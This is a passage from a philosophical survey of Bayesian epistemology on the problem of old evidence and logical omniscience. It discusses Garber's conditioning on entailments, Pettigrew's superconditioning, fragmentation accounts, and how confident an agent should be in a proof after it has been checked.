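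Garber found Good's rule too loose because it lets an agent's confidence in H fall, stay the same or rise when the agent sees that H implies E. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.4 in H and 0.3 in "H and E". On seeing the implication, it must make the two equal. It can lower H to 0.3, raise "H and E" to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. Garber suspected that in practice the change depends on how strongly the agent expected the implication, a credence that dynamic probability leaves out. He also disliked having one rule for observations and another for proofs. His most serious complaint was that the rule requires no change when the agent already knows E. If c(E) = 1, then the credence in E given H is already 1 before the proof.

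### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, advances slightly with each orbit, faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known of this anomaly for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his gravitational field equations account for it. He had not used the anomaly to construct the theory. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style*, recalls that Einstein wrote of having heart palpitations when he made the discovery.

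In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians cannot explain why the anomaly in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity. Einstein was already certain of the anomaly, so conditioning on it left his credence in the field equations unchanged. On the Bayesian account, it therefore could not support the theory. Glymour found the same pattern in Copernicus's use of observations made over millennia and in Newton's use of Kepler's laws. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

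Garber split the problem of old evidence in two. The first part is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for general relativity, even though mentioning it no longer raises our confidence in the theory. Garber was content to answer that the orbit would have raised our confidence if we had not known of it. The second part is why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, although he had known of the anomaly all along. The first answer cannot explain this, because his confidence actually rose. Garber argued that Einstein had learned that general relativity entails the anomaly. This fits the fact that a theory built to yield a known fact gains nothing when its author "discovers" that it does. A logically omniscient scientist would be in that author's position with every theory, since he would see all its consequences the moment he thought of it. Bayesians therefore need an account of logical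 learning even if they care only about empirical science.

Garber had to allow "H entails E" a credence below 1 so that Einstein could conditionalise on it. He distinguished two uses for a Bayesian theory. One is to describe a scientific robot with a single language that can express every hypothesis, all possible evidence and all of mathematics. The possible states of the world are then the logically possible ones, so the robot must be logically omniscient. The other is to serve as a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. The scientist can enter "H entails E" as one more unanalysed sentence, true in some of the calculator's states and false in others. The scientist still knows what the sentence means, but the calculation doesn't use that knowledge.

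Garber added one rule so that the sentence "H entails E" would behave somewhat like an entailment. The agent must give no credence to the combination of H, "H entails E" and not-E. An agent that becomes certain of the entailment by ordinary conditionalisation must then have a credence of 1 in E given H, as Good required. Garber proved that this rule doesn't bring omniscience back, because a coherent agent can obey it and still have credences strictly between 0 and 1 in nearly all such sentences.

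In his numerical example, an agent is certain of E and has a credence of 0.4 in H and 0.4 in the entailment, distributed as follows.

| | H entails E | H does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in a hypothesis H about the planets, credence 0.4 that H entails the evidence E, and credence 0.3 that H is true and entails E. When the agent learns that H entails E, it rules out the cases where H does not entail E. Its credence in H rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, although it has learned nothing new about the planets.

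The rise comes from how the agent spread its credences. With 0.16 in the top left cell and the same totals, H and the entailment would be independent and the proof would leave H at 0.4. With 0.08 there, the proof would lower H to 0.2. In general, the proof supports H if and only if the agent thought the entailment more likely if H is true (0.75 in the table) than if H is false (about 0.17). Garber admitted that he had no illuminating account of when an agent ought to think this. Proving that a hypothesis in biology entails Kepler's laws would hardly support the hypothesis. Garber's theorem shows that old evidence can support a new theory through a proof, but historians would have to show that Einstein's credences made the entailment more likely if his theory was true than if it was false.

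### When a proof should raise confidence

Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, filled part of this gap with help from the philosophers David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore. He noticed that Garber's condition doesn't require E to be known, or even true. His example is Newton's explanation of the tides. Jeffrey guesses that when Newton framed his theory of gravitation, he didn't know the details, such as how long after the Moon's passage high water comes, but knew where to find people who did. Newton expected the theory to imply something definite about the tides and hoped that the implication would be true.

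Let T be the proposition that the theory implies the truth about the tides. Suppose Newton was sure that the theory implied some definite account of them. A true theory implies nothing false, so he was also sure of T given that the theory is true. Learning T therefore had to raise his credence in the theory, unless he was already certain of T. For example, if his credence was 0.4 in the theory and 0.5 in T, his credence that both were true was also 0.4, so learning T would raise his credence in the theory to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

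The result needs another condition when an implication is surprising. Jeffrey imagines a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the stretching of light as it climbs away from a massive body. This should make people trust the theory less, because a theory of acupuncture that implies facts about starlight probably implies everything and is therefore inconsistent. The general theorem excludes such cases. Under it, learning that a theory implies the truth about a subject supports the theory if the agent was not already sure that the theory implied nothing false about the subject, and if merely learning that the theory implies something about the subject would not make the agent more doubtful of it. Newton's theory meets both conditions, but the acupuncture theory fails the second. The theorem is more informative than Garber's inequality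 because an agent can often judge what a theory should cover long before it can derive anything from it.

### Was it the proof or the planet?

Howson thinks this approach identifies the wrong thing as the evidence. Physicists, including Einstein, have said that Mercury's motion confirmed general relativity. Garber implies that they were mistaken and that the entailment of that motion confirmed the theory instead. But once formal sentences are coded as numbers, whether one entails another is a fact of arithmetic, and Howson finds it bizarre that a fact of arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity.

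Howson also repeats a complaint by the philosopher Ellery Eells about Garber's proposal. The agent must be certain of "if U then V" whenever this is a tautology in its language, yet it may doubt "H entails E" for sentences of exactly the same form. Howson calls this selective blindness. Garber had noticed the oddity and offered an optional rule that makes the agent certain of the entailment in such cases. The rule barely weakens his proposal, because derivations like that of a planet's orbit aren't done with truth tables. But the complaint does show that the proposal is partly artificial, since the agent's doubts depend on which sentences someone entered as unanalysed units rather than on what it has checked, as a real agent's would.

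Howson's alternative, which he credits to the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The odds on a theory after some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. Howson reads these probabilities as degrees of plausibility relative to stated background information, and denies that the anomaly must have a probability of 1 just because it is already well known. Suppose the theory starts with a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and the anomaly has a probability of 0.01 if the theory is false. The theory entails the anomaly, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.01 = 100. On this account, the orbital anomaly itself confirms the theory, raising its odds to 100 to 9 and its probability to about 0.92.

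Howson's account explains why Mercury's orbit is evidence for general relativity better than Garber's does, but it doesn't fully explain what happened to Einstein in 1915. Howson describes his calculation as one a Bayesian robot might perform when told that the theory entails the anomaly. Before then, the robot isn't justified in using 1 as the numerator of the ratio, and Howson doesn't say what it should use instead.

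The two accounts can be combined. Suppose we keep Howson's illustrative numbers and the robot begins with a credence of 0.1, independent of whether the theory is true, that the theory entails the anomaly. If the theory is true but doesn't entail the anomaly, the robot gives the anomaly a probability of 0.01. The probability of the anomaly given the theory is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and taking the known orbit into account raises the theory's probability from 0.1 to about 0.55. A proof of the entailment then raises it to 0.92. If the robot had obtained the proof without knowing the orbit, the theory's probability would have stayed at 0.1. Learning the arithmetical fact changes how strongly the orbit supports the theory, but the fact by itself supports nothing about gravity, which answers Howson's charge of bizarreness.

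Most later repairs try to make Garber's approach depend less on strict entailment and on certainty about E. In *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) replace "H entails E" with the claim that H is a satisfactory explanation of E, and add a second claim, that H's nearest competitor is a satisfactory explanation of E. They give four constraints on how these claims bear on H, and show that if the constraints hold, learning the first claim raises the credence in H, whatever the credence in E. This suits sciences where theories seldom entail data without approximations and extra assumptions. Howson objects that if the agent's background information already settles what counts as a satisfactory explanation, then the claim follows from that information and should have had a credence of 1 all along. This objection again demands omniscience, so it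 has force only against someone who accepts that demand.

Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's original solution for the sake of argument but argues that this generalisation and a similar one by Jan Sprenger are either unsound or under-motivated. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, consider none of the existing solutions definitive and propose that a theory gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known evidence. If so, a proof that a rival theory can't produce Mercury's orbit would support Einstein's theory, just as his own derivation did.

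### What else a proof teaches

Garber's agent conditionalises only on the statement that H entails E, but how an agent learns a statement can also matter. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) gives an example in which two people each toss a coin and an onlooker learns that at least one coin landed heads. If the onlooker reads on a sign that the coins did not both land tails, their credence in two heads should be 1/3. If they instead see one of the coins land heads, without being able to tell whose it is, their credence should be 1/2. Conditionalising on "at least one landed heads" gives 1/3 in both cases.

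The usual reply is that an agent should conditionalise on everything it has learned, including how the news arrived. Yablo answers that a full description of what was learned would be too complicated for anyone to have had prior credences about it, and he proposes a more general rule. His examples are not about mathematics, but the way an agent learns of an entailment can matter too. A physicist who hears from a trusted colleague that a theory entails an anomaly learns less than one who follows the derivation and sees that it needs no adjustable constants. The second physicist could reasonably end up more confident in the theory, even if both are equally sure of the entailment.

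Jeffrey's earlier rule for experiences that leave an agent short of certainty also applies to a proof that may contain an error. The agent averages its credence in H given the entailment and its credence in H given no entailment, weighting each by how likely it now thinks that case is. If a proof leaves Garber's agent 95% sure of the entailment, its credence in H becomes 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.17, or about 0.72, instead of the 0.75 it would have if it were certain. This works as long as the proof doesn't also change either of the two conditional credences.

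### Learning without a sentence to learn

Pettigrew holds that an agent can learn logic in two ways, and that Garber's model covers only the first. In the first, the agent becomes certain of a sentence in which it already has a credence, such as "H entails E", and should then conditionalise. In the second, it rules out some of its personal possibilities (the states it has not yet excluded) without having a credence in any sentence stating that they are ruled out.

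Neither way can replace the other. If Einstein has credences only in H and E, the closest he can come to learning the entailment is to rule out the possibility that H is true and E is false. He already gave that possibility no credence, so ruling it out changes nothing. He therefore needs a credence in the entailment as a separate sentence. But someone can have a credence in the sentence "H entails E" without grasping what it means. To grasp it, she must rule out the possibility that H and "H entails E" are true and E is false. None of her three sentences is false in that case and true in every other, so learning one of them can't rule out exactly that possibility. She could add a longer sentence that would, but she would then have to learn what that sentence means, which raises the same problem.

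Pettigrew proposes superconditioning for this kind of learning. The agent's credences are a weighted average over its personal possibilities, so it can treat the weights as if they were credences in those possibilities.

1. Find weights on the possibilities that reproduce the agent's present credences.
2. When the agent rules out some possibilities, set their weights to zero.
3. Scale up the remaining weights until they sum to 1, and read the new credences off them.

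In his example the agent has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C, and knows that C is "A or B". It is about to construct a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true. It has not assigned a credence to "A and B", so it can't simply conditionalise.

| | Before | If both are true | If not both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on A and B | 2/12 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on A alone | 1/12 | 0 | 1/10 |
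| Weight on B alone | 6/12 | 0 | 6/10 |
| Weight on neither | 3/12 | 0 | 3/10 |
| Credence in A | 1/4 | 1 | 1/10 |
| Credence in B | 2/3 | 1 | 3/5 |
| Credence in C | 3/4 | 1 | 7/10 |

The first column of weights gives A a total of 2/12 + 1/12 = 1/4, and the same calculation gives the correct totals for B and C. If the agent finds that A and B are not both true, the remaining weights total 10/12. Dividing each of them by 10/12 gives the last column.

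Two theorems support the rule. One, by Pettigrew, extends a betting argument by David Lewis to cover learning that no sentence expresses. Lewis showed that anyone who plans to update on a sentence other than by conditionalising is open to a sure loss. Pettigrew's theorem states that an agent is open to a sure loss, through bets it accepts now and later, if and only if its plan is not a superconditioning plan. Suppose the agent above planned to move its credence in A to 1 if both are true and to 3/10, instead of 1/10, if they are not. It would then plan to become more confident in A whatever it found. A bookmaker could buy a $100 bet on A from the agent today for $25 and sell it back for at least $30 once the agent has completed the truth table, so the agent would lose at least $5 in every case. Superconditioning prevents this because it makes the present credence an average of the planned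 ones, which in the table is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4.

The other theorem concerns total inaccuracy, which is the inaccuracy of the agent's present credences plus that of its later ones. Some alternative pair of present and later credences has a lower total in every possibility if and only if the agent's plan breaks the rule. Pettigrew can't use the better-known argument that conditionalising has the best expected accuracy, because computing that expectation requires a credence in each separate possibility, and the agent has none.

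Both theorems are about plans, which limits how they apply to proofs. An agent computing a truth table can list the possible results in advance. But someone looking for a proof in an unfamiliar field may find a connection she had never thought of, and then she has no plan to follow. She can plan for finding nothing by Friday, but not for a discovery she can't yet describe.

Even with a plan, the rule may not determine the agent's new credences. In the table above, only one set of weights fits the agent's credences. But at the earlier stage, when the agent doesn't know that C is "A or B", it has eight possibilities and gives A, B and C a credence of 0.5 each, which several sets of weights fit. If it puts half the weight on all three being true and half on all three being false, learning what C means changes nothing. If it spreads the weight evenly over the eight, C rises to 0.75. If it puts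 half on A and C being true without B and half on B being true alone, it becomes certain that A and C are true and B is false. Superconditioning permits all three plans. Garber rejected dynamic probability because it let an agent's confidence rise, fall or stay the same after a proof, and superconditioning has the same problem whenever the agent's credences don't determine the weight of each possibility.

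## Is computing an answer the same as observing one?

Pettigrew treats reasoning and perception alike, because each rules out possibilities that were still open to the agent. Hacking had already argued that a theory of rational action need not distinguish between the ways people acquire knowledge. Someone deciding whether to bet on a digit of pi needs to know how likely each digit is and how much effort it would take to find out, whether by arithmetic or by looking it up.

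One of Hacking's examples was the work of Joseph Plateau, a nineteenth-century Belgian physicist who dipped wire frames in soapy water. Surface tension pulls the film on a frame into a shape with as little area as it can reach. Finding the surface of least area across a given frame is a problem in pure mathematics, yet Plateau could find such surfaces with soap films before mathematicians could prove the results. The method can fail, because a film can settle into a shape that has less area than similar shapes but not the least possible. Calculations can also go wrong, so fallibility doesn't distinguish observing an answer from computing one.

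Hacking also compared someone multiplying in binary with a newcomer to the London Underground. Someone can know the rules of binary multiplication without having worked out a particular product, just as the newcomer can read the map without having worked out how to get to Hampstead. Both know how to find the answer they lack and have to decide whether finding it is worth the time, even though we would normally call the product a matter of logic and the route a matter of fact.

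### Inside information

A betting argument also suggests that computing an answer is like observing one. Suppose an agent has measured the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, at 20 and 21 metres, but hasn't worked out the third. It pays $40 for a bet that returns $100 if the third side is longer than 30 metres. The bookie may have measured that side with a tape or calculated it using Pythagoras' theorem. Either way, the bookie knows that it is 29 metres long and that the agent will lose. We don't usually call people irrational for losing to someone with inside information, such as a bookie who knows that the favourite in a horse race is lame. A bookie who has done the calculation has the same kind of advantage as one who has measured the side.

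The agent can also protect itself against both bookies in the same way. If either one keeps winning, the agent can infer that the bookie knows more and stop betting. It doesn't need to find out whether the bookie measures or calculates.

We would criticise the agent for losing only if it could have found the answer easily enough. The same standard applies whether it could have calculated the answer from the two measurements it already had, or might have had a tape measure in its pocket and could have measured it directly.

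### Why logic might be different

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, rejects this parity. He defends an asymmetry thesis that rationality requires omniscience and infallibility about logic but not about the empirical world. Richard Foley had objected that there is no good reason to treat the two differently. Foley argued that if knowing every logical truth is an ideal people can approximate, so is knowing every empirical truth, yet nobody thinks that ignorance of empirical facts always falls short of ideal rationality.

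Smithies answers with a thought experiment about a demon that makes false things seem true. If the demon shows someone a landscape that isn't there, she may be wrong about almost everything around her and still be perfectly rational. But if it makes contradictions seem true to her, and makes "A and B" seem false when A and B are both true, it has damaged her rationality.

He also uses an argument from the philosopher David Christensen. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that cubs mean danger, but fails to draw the conclusion. Cherry knows the same about cubs, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither believes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. If we removed every mistake like Kelly's, we would eventually arrive at logical omniscience, but even with perfect reasoning Cherry would not know where Kelly is.

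Smithies explains the asymmetry by where justification comes from. Experience justifies empirical beliefs, while a logical truth itself provides the justification for believing it, so people have that justification before they do any reasoning. On this account, a proof gives no new reason to believe a theorem. Someone who guesses a theorem has as much justification for believing it as someone who proves it, but only the prover's belief is justified, because only she formed it through good reasoning. The experience of working through the proof let her use a justification she already had.

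The demon argument is most convincing for very simple logic. Someone who can't see that "A and B" is true when A and B are both true will also have trouble reasoning about landscapes, so we have a separate reason to call her irrational. If the demon instead alters the ten-thousandth digit of pi in every book and on every computer screen, the people it deceives are wrong about a mathematical truth, but they seem no less rational than the person looking at the imaginary landscape.

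Christensen's example can also be explained another way. Kelly could discover the danger with a second's thought, whereas Cherry would have to go and find her. Suppose Cherry had agreed to look out for Kelly and had an unread message on her phone that said where Kelly was. Not reading it would seem about as careless as Kelly's failure to think, even though reading a message is observation. In both cases, we may be criticising the failure to take a very easy step.

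### Information the agent already has

Another argument against treating computing an answer as the same as observing one is that an agent who works something out already had the information. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker illustrates this with a simple machine, which *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses in detail. The machine receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Their states together determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on this while the components are unconnected. Adding a third component that compares their states gives the machine access to information it was already carrying.

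Schwarz makes the same point about people in *Logical omniscience* (2026). He first sets aside cases in which someone's ignorance is really about words. A person walking around in a T-shirt may say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, and is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale. Similarly, someone who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means may say he doesn't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces.

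Schwarz thinks many other cases don't work like this. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. For example, 87 is divisible by 3 because 8 + 7 = 15 is. His daughter already knew everything in the explanation, and it only helped her make that knowledge explicit.

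The same is true of his chess player who overlooks a checkmate. Someone could explain that the opponent can now move a bishop, that the player then has only two replies, and that both allow checkmate. None of this would be new information to the player, who knew how the pieces move and could see where they stood.

This is why Schwarz finds no plausible way to describe an impossible situation in which the move was safe. The description could say that the bishop couldn't reach the crucial square, or that its move wasn't a threat that needed an answer, but the player believed neither. Any such description would also misrepresent the problem as ignorance, when the player had trouble accessing information they already had.

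Whether Schwarz's daughter learned anything depends on what we mean by information. If information is whatever distinguishes one way the world could be from another, she gained none, because the rule for 3 holds however the world turns out. If it is what a person can act on, she gained some, since she can now, for example, use the same argument to show that the rule also works for 9. A decision theory needs the second meaning, because the chess player can't choose a better move using information he fails to bring to mind.

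People can also fail to access ordinary facts they already know. They forget where they left their keys, for example, and remember when they retrace their steps. If the daughter's lesson isn't like an observation because she already had the information, then remembering where the keys are isn't like one either. So the distinction between having information and being able to use it isn't the same as Smithies's distinction between logic and the empirical world.

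### Fragmented credences

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build a decision theory around an agent's access to information. They want to require agents to respect obvious entailments without requiring omniscience, and they show that this is impossible if each agent has a single set of credences. An agent respects an entailment when it is no more confident of the premise than of the conclusion. An agent that respects every obvious step of a long proof therefore also respects the entailment from its first line to its last, even if that entailment isn't obvious.

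They therefore give the agent several sets of credences, each applying in particular conditions. They take this idea, called fragmentation, from Stalnaker and the philosopher David Lewis. In one of their examples, two people try to complete an English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other would use the word correctly in an essay, and would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" is a word ending in MT. A list of what she knows doesn't fully describe her, because she can use that knowledge for some tasks and not others. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) applies the same idea to imperfect recall and to the difference between knowing a fact and knowing how to do something.

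Elga and Rayo represent such a person with a table in which each row pairs a condition, such as working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind, with a coherent set of credences. She should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the credences for her current condition. A logically competent agent respects the obvious entailments among the sentences she is attending to, but no single row has to contain them all. Elga and Rayo give the logician Gottlob Frege as an example. He understood every obvious step in his own system but had not attended to the steps that led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902.

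They also model thinking. Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. Let S mean that it is sunny and W that it is windy. The sentence is

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

If Watson's credence in the sentence is 0.2, the bet looks worth £20 to him. But he can also stop to think. He notices that the first part, "(S and not-W) or S", is true exactly when S is, and later that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. The whole sentence therefore means that it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both. At each step Watson conditionalises every row of his table on what he has just noticed, until his credence in the sentence reaches 0 and he declines the bet.

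Although this model is based on the idea that thinking gives access to information, it applies the same updating rule to thoughts and observations. Elga and Rayo can do this without impossible worlds because they treat what Watson notices as information about how words such as "and" and "or" work, and words could have worked differently. The model therefore supports updating on a computed answer by the same rule as on an observed one, even if Watson in some sense knew the answer all along.

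Schwarz thinks fragmentation is more promising than impossible worlds but still "a crude simplification". The fragmentation models he knows of don't explain why people can often put together two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. He compares memory to a database that stores information in many formats. A search can fail because part of the database is poorly indexed, or because its contents are too hard to convert into the required format. He isn't sure that any simple general theory can describe all the ways a search might fail.

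*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* draws on earlier critics to make a related objection more precise. Suppose a student can see that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third, and can answer questions about both steps on the same occasion. Because the student's credences for that occasion are coherent, they must also respect the entailment from the first formula to the third, which the student may be unable to see. Dividing the student's mind into rows doesn't help, because the problem arises within one row.

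The article explains the failure by limits on processing instead of fragments. It describes a machine that tests whether one formula entails another by applying a rule of inference to the first until it produces the second or runs out of time. If the machine has time for either of the student's two steps but not both, it fails to detect the longer entailment, even though its beliefs are not in separate compartments.

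The article makes a similar criticism of one of Lewis's own examples. Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He said his beliefs were divided into fragments. One contained the street's direction, another contained the railroad's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. But the fragment with the street's direction then entails that the railroad does not run north to south, and Lewis may never have been disposed to act on that conclusion. If he had wanted to follow the railroad, he might have set off north or south.

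These objections show that fragmentation is an incomplete account of how people think. They also count against any model that requires perfectly coherent credences over everything the agent is considering. But they don't show that an agent should respond differently to a computed answer and an observed one. The machine with a time limit, for example, could learn of the longer entailment either by computing for longer or by receiving a message that reports the result.

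### Different advice or different descriptions?

Another of Elga and Rayo's examples helps show what depends on the dispute. Holmes's enemy Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Reading the note takes slightly more effort than answering without it. Under the orthodox theory, Watson is already certain of the answer, so he should not make the effort. On both Hacking's view and the access view, he should read the note, but for different reasons. For Hacking, Watson hasn't ruled out the wrong answers, while on the access view he can't retrieve the right one in time.

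Smithies can agree too, because he separates ideal standards of rationality from ordinary standards that allow for human limits. Christensen describes someone who has checked a fairly complex proof several times and must decide whether to bet a house against a nickel that it is correct. Smithies says this person should take the bet by ideal standards but refuse it by ordinary ones. He compares the case to that of a squash player after a humiliating defeat. Ideally the player would shake his opponent's hand, but if he is so angry that he might lash out with his racquet, he should leave the court immediately.

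Smithies also considers a list of fifty theorems and fifty false statements that are too complicated for a person to tell apart. By ordinary standards, the person should have a credence of 0.5 in each. Suppose someone offers bets on all hundred statements, each costing $40 and paying $100 if the statement is true. On both Hacking's view and Smithies's ordinary standards, the person should buy them all, for a profit of $1,000. An ideal agent would buy only the fifty winning bets and make $3,000, but the person could do the same only by guessing which fifty they are.

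Elga and Rayo's fragmentation theory and Pettigrew's account can differ on which bets are rational. Suppose someone offers the struggling puzzle solver a bet that no English word ends in MT. While she isn't thinking of "dreamt", her credence that there is no such word may be high, so buying the bet can be rational under Elga and Rayo's rule. On Pettigrew's account, she has already learned how to spell "dreamt", which appears to rule out every possibility in which she would win, so buying the bet would be irrational. Pettigrew could avoid this result by saying that the solver hasn't ruled out those possibilities until she makes the connection, in which case the two theories would agree. The disagreement is about when something a person once learned should count as available to her, and it would also arise for a forgotten observation.

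The access view also helps in choosing which computation to try. Running through the alphabet may bring the word to mind if the puzzle solver has it stored somewhere, but if she has never come across it, she needs a dictionary. A defender of parity can take this into account by estimating how likely each method is to work and how long it will take. Schwarz's questions about memory therefore affect these estimates but don't require a different decision rule.

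### The cost of thinking

Pettigrew explains the asymmetry in a way that keeps Hacking's parity. The explanation considers an agent with no limits on its computation, processing or storage, which can acquire any logical knowledge immediately and without using up resources. I. J. Good's theorem about free information implies that this agent should acquire all the logical knowledge that might improve its decisions, and a version of the theorem for accuracy gives it a reason to acquire the rest. But gathering empirical evidence may still use up resources. To count the books in a library, for instance, the agent might have to travel there, and knowing the number might not be worth the journey. Ideal agents should therefore be logically omniscient but need not be empirically omniscient.

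Pettigrew reaches Smithies's conclusion about ideal agents for a different reason. Smithies thinks that uncertainty about a logical truth is always a departure from ideal rationality, however much effort it would take to remove. For Pettigrew, the ideal agent's uncertainty would be a fault because the agent could have removed it without effort. His explanation fits the cases of Kelly and Cherry, and also explains why we expect a logic teacher to be certain of a formula that a first-year student may reasonably doubt. The teacher can check it in a moment, while the student needs more effort to do so.

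The explanation assumes that reasoning is unlimited in a very strong sense. Even with free electricity and unlimited memory, a computer could not be Pettigrew's ideal agent, because no program can decide the validity of every sentence of first-order logic.

The asymmetry also depends on observation taking effort. If the ideal agent could observe everything without effort, the same argument would require it to know every empirical fact as well. For people, observing can take less effort than computing. Someone with a thermometer on the wall can learn the temperature at a glance, but might need hours with a pencil to find the fiftieth digit of pi.

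## How sure should an agent be once it has a proof?

Someone who works out the fiftieth digit of pi by hand can get it wrong. A correct calculation would give the right digit, but they have to judge whether theirs was correct, based on how long it was, how careful they were and how often they have made mistakes before. Similarly, a valid proof from true axioms can't have a false conclusion, but an agent can still doubt whether the reasoning in front of it is a valid proof.

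In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise*, David Hume concluded from this that "all knowledge degenerates into probability". He observed that no mathematician fully trusts a result on first finding it. A mathematician's confidence grows each time he goes over the proof, grows more when his friends approve, and is greatest when scholars in general accept the result. Merchants likewise rely on the way they lay out their accounts as well as on the accountant's skill.

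Hume thought this was true even of the simplest sums. A long addition is a series of additions of two numbers, so if each of these were certain, the total would be certain too, and nobody thinks the total of a long column is certain. Someone who gets one addition in 10,000 wrong will add up a column of 1,000 numbers correctly only about 90% of the time, so a doubt too small to notice in one addition can matter a great deal in a long sum.

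Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, in *Reasoning* (1785; modernised text 2006), agreed that people are fallible but denied that this turns demonstration into probability. He held that a real demonstration remains one whatever anybody thinks of it, and that a mistaken one is no proof at all. Hume and Reid can both be right, because Reid is describing the proof and Hume is describing the confidence of the person who has it.

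### Does checking wear belief away?

Hume went further and argued that once we have estimated how reliable we are, we must allow for mistakes in that estimate, then for mistakes in the allowance, and so on without end. Each new doubt lowers our confidence, so strict reasoning would end in "a total extinction of belief and evidence". He didn't think anyone could live by this argument, because we go on believing by nature, but he could find no error in it.

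Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, applies Hume's argument to a practical case. Someone has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. They have solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, so they should pay up to $50 to insure against a mistake. Hume's advice is useful up to this point. Now they doubt the 95% figure and check their records, which confirm it. According to Hume, their confidence in the answer must still fall, because this second judgment is itself only probable. The main reply, which Millican quotes from Reid, is that the second judgment is "favourable to my first judgment, and therefore, as I apprehend, must strengthen it".

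Hume's arithmetic is also doubtful, because an answer can be right even when the estimate of the solver's reliability is wrong. Suppose the answer is 95% likely to be right if the estimate is sound and 60% likely if it isn't, and that the same two figures apply at every further level of doubt. One level of doubt about the estimate lowers the credence in the answer from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.9325. Another lowers it to about 0.926, and further levels never bring it below 0.923. Hume may have been thinking instead of a message passed along a line of people, any of whom may garble it. If each person is 95% reliable, the message has about a 36% chance of surviving twenty people and less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred.

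Millican himself objects that nobody has a duty to climb these levels. Another level helps only if it brings new information. If the person finds that their past estimates of their own reliability were three percentage points too high, they should lower 95% to 92% and pay up to $80 for the insurance, but their answer to the equation should stay the same. Someone with no record of such estimates has no basis for a correction and would do better to re-examine the original reasoning, as Reid advised.

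### How much a check is worth

A successful check multiplies the odds on a statement by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of passing the check if the statement is true divided by the chance of passing if it is false. The orbit of Mercury changed the odds on general relativity in the same way in Howson's calculation.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture when somebody submits a proof of it, and a referee finds no mistake. The agent thought the referee had an 80% chance of finding no mistake if the conjecture was true, and a 2% chance if it was false, because the proof would then contain an error that the referee had to miss. The ratio is 0.8/0.02 = 40, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 40:1 and the credence to about 0.976. An agent that began with a credence of 0.01 would reach only 0.29, so a surprising theorem needs more checking than an expected one to reach the same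 credence.

The agent should be less sure of the proof than of the theorem, because a true statement can have a faulty proof. Suppose the 80% consists of a 76% chance that the proof is valid and a 4% chance that it is faulty but the referee misses the fault. The agent's credence that the proof is valid is then 0.38/0.41, or about 0.93. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the error in Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof that four colours are enough for any map (Fallis 2002, *What Do Mathematicians Want?*). The theorem is still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1976.

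A very long proof can leave an agent in a similar position. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, runs to around 10,000 pages, and no one person has followed all of it. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, accepts that the proof almost certainly contains invalid steps but thinks there is good reason to believe that mathematicians can repair them. Fallis adds that nobody has found a group missing from the list, which is some evidence for the classification that doesn't depend on reading the proof.

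How much a second referee adds depends on whether the two would make the same mistakes. If the conjecture is true and the first referee passed the proof, the chance that the second will pass it too is, say, 0.96. If the conjecture is false and the referees' oversights are unrelated, the chance is still 0.02, so the second check multiplies the odds by 48, to 1,920 to 1. But if half of the faulty proofs that get past the first referee use a false lemma that everyone in the field accepts, the second referee will miss all of those and 2% of the rest. The chance of passing a proof of a false statement is then 0.51, so the second check less than doubles the odds, to about 75 to 1. A third referee from the same field would add almost nothing. A different proof that doesn't use the lemma would help much more.

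### The Miller–Rabin test

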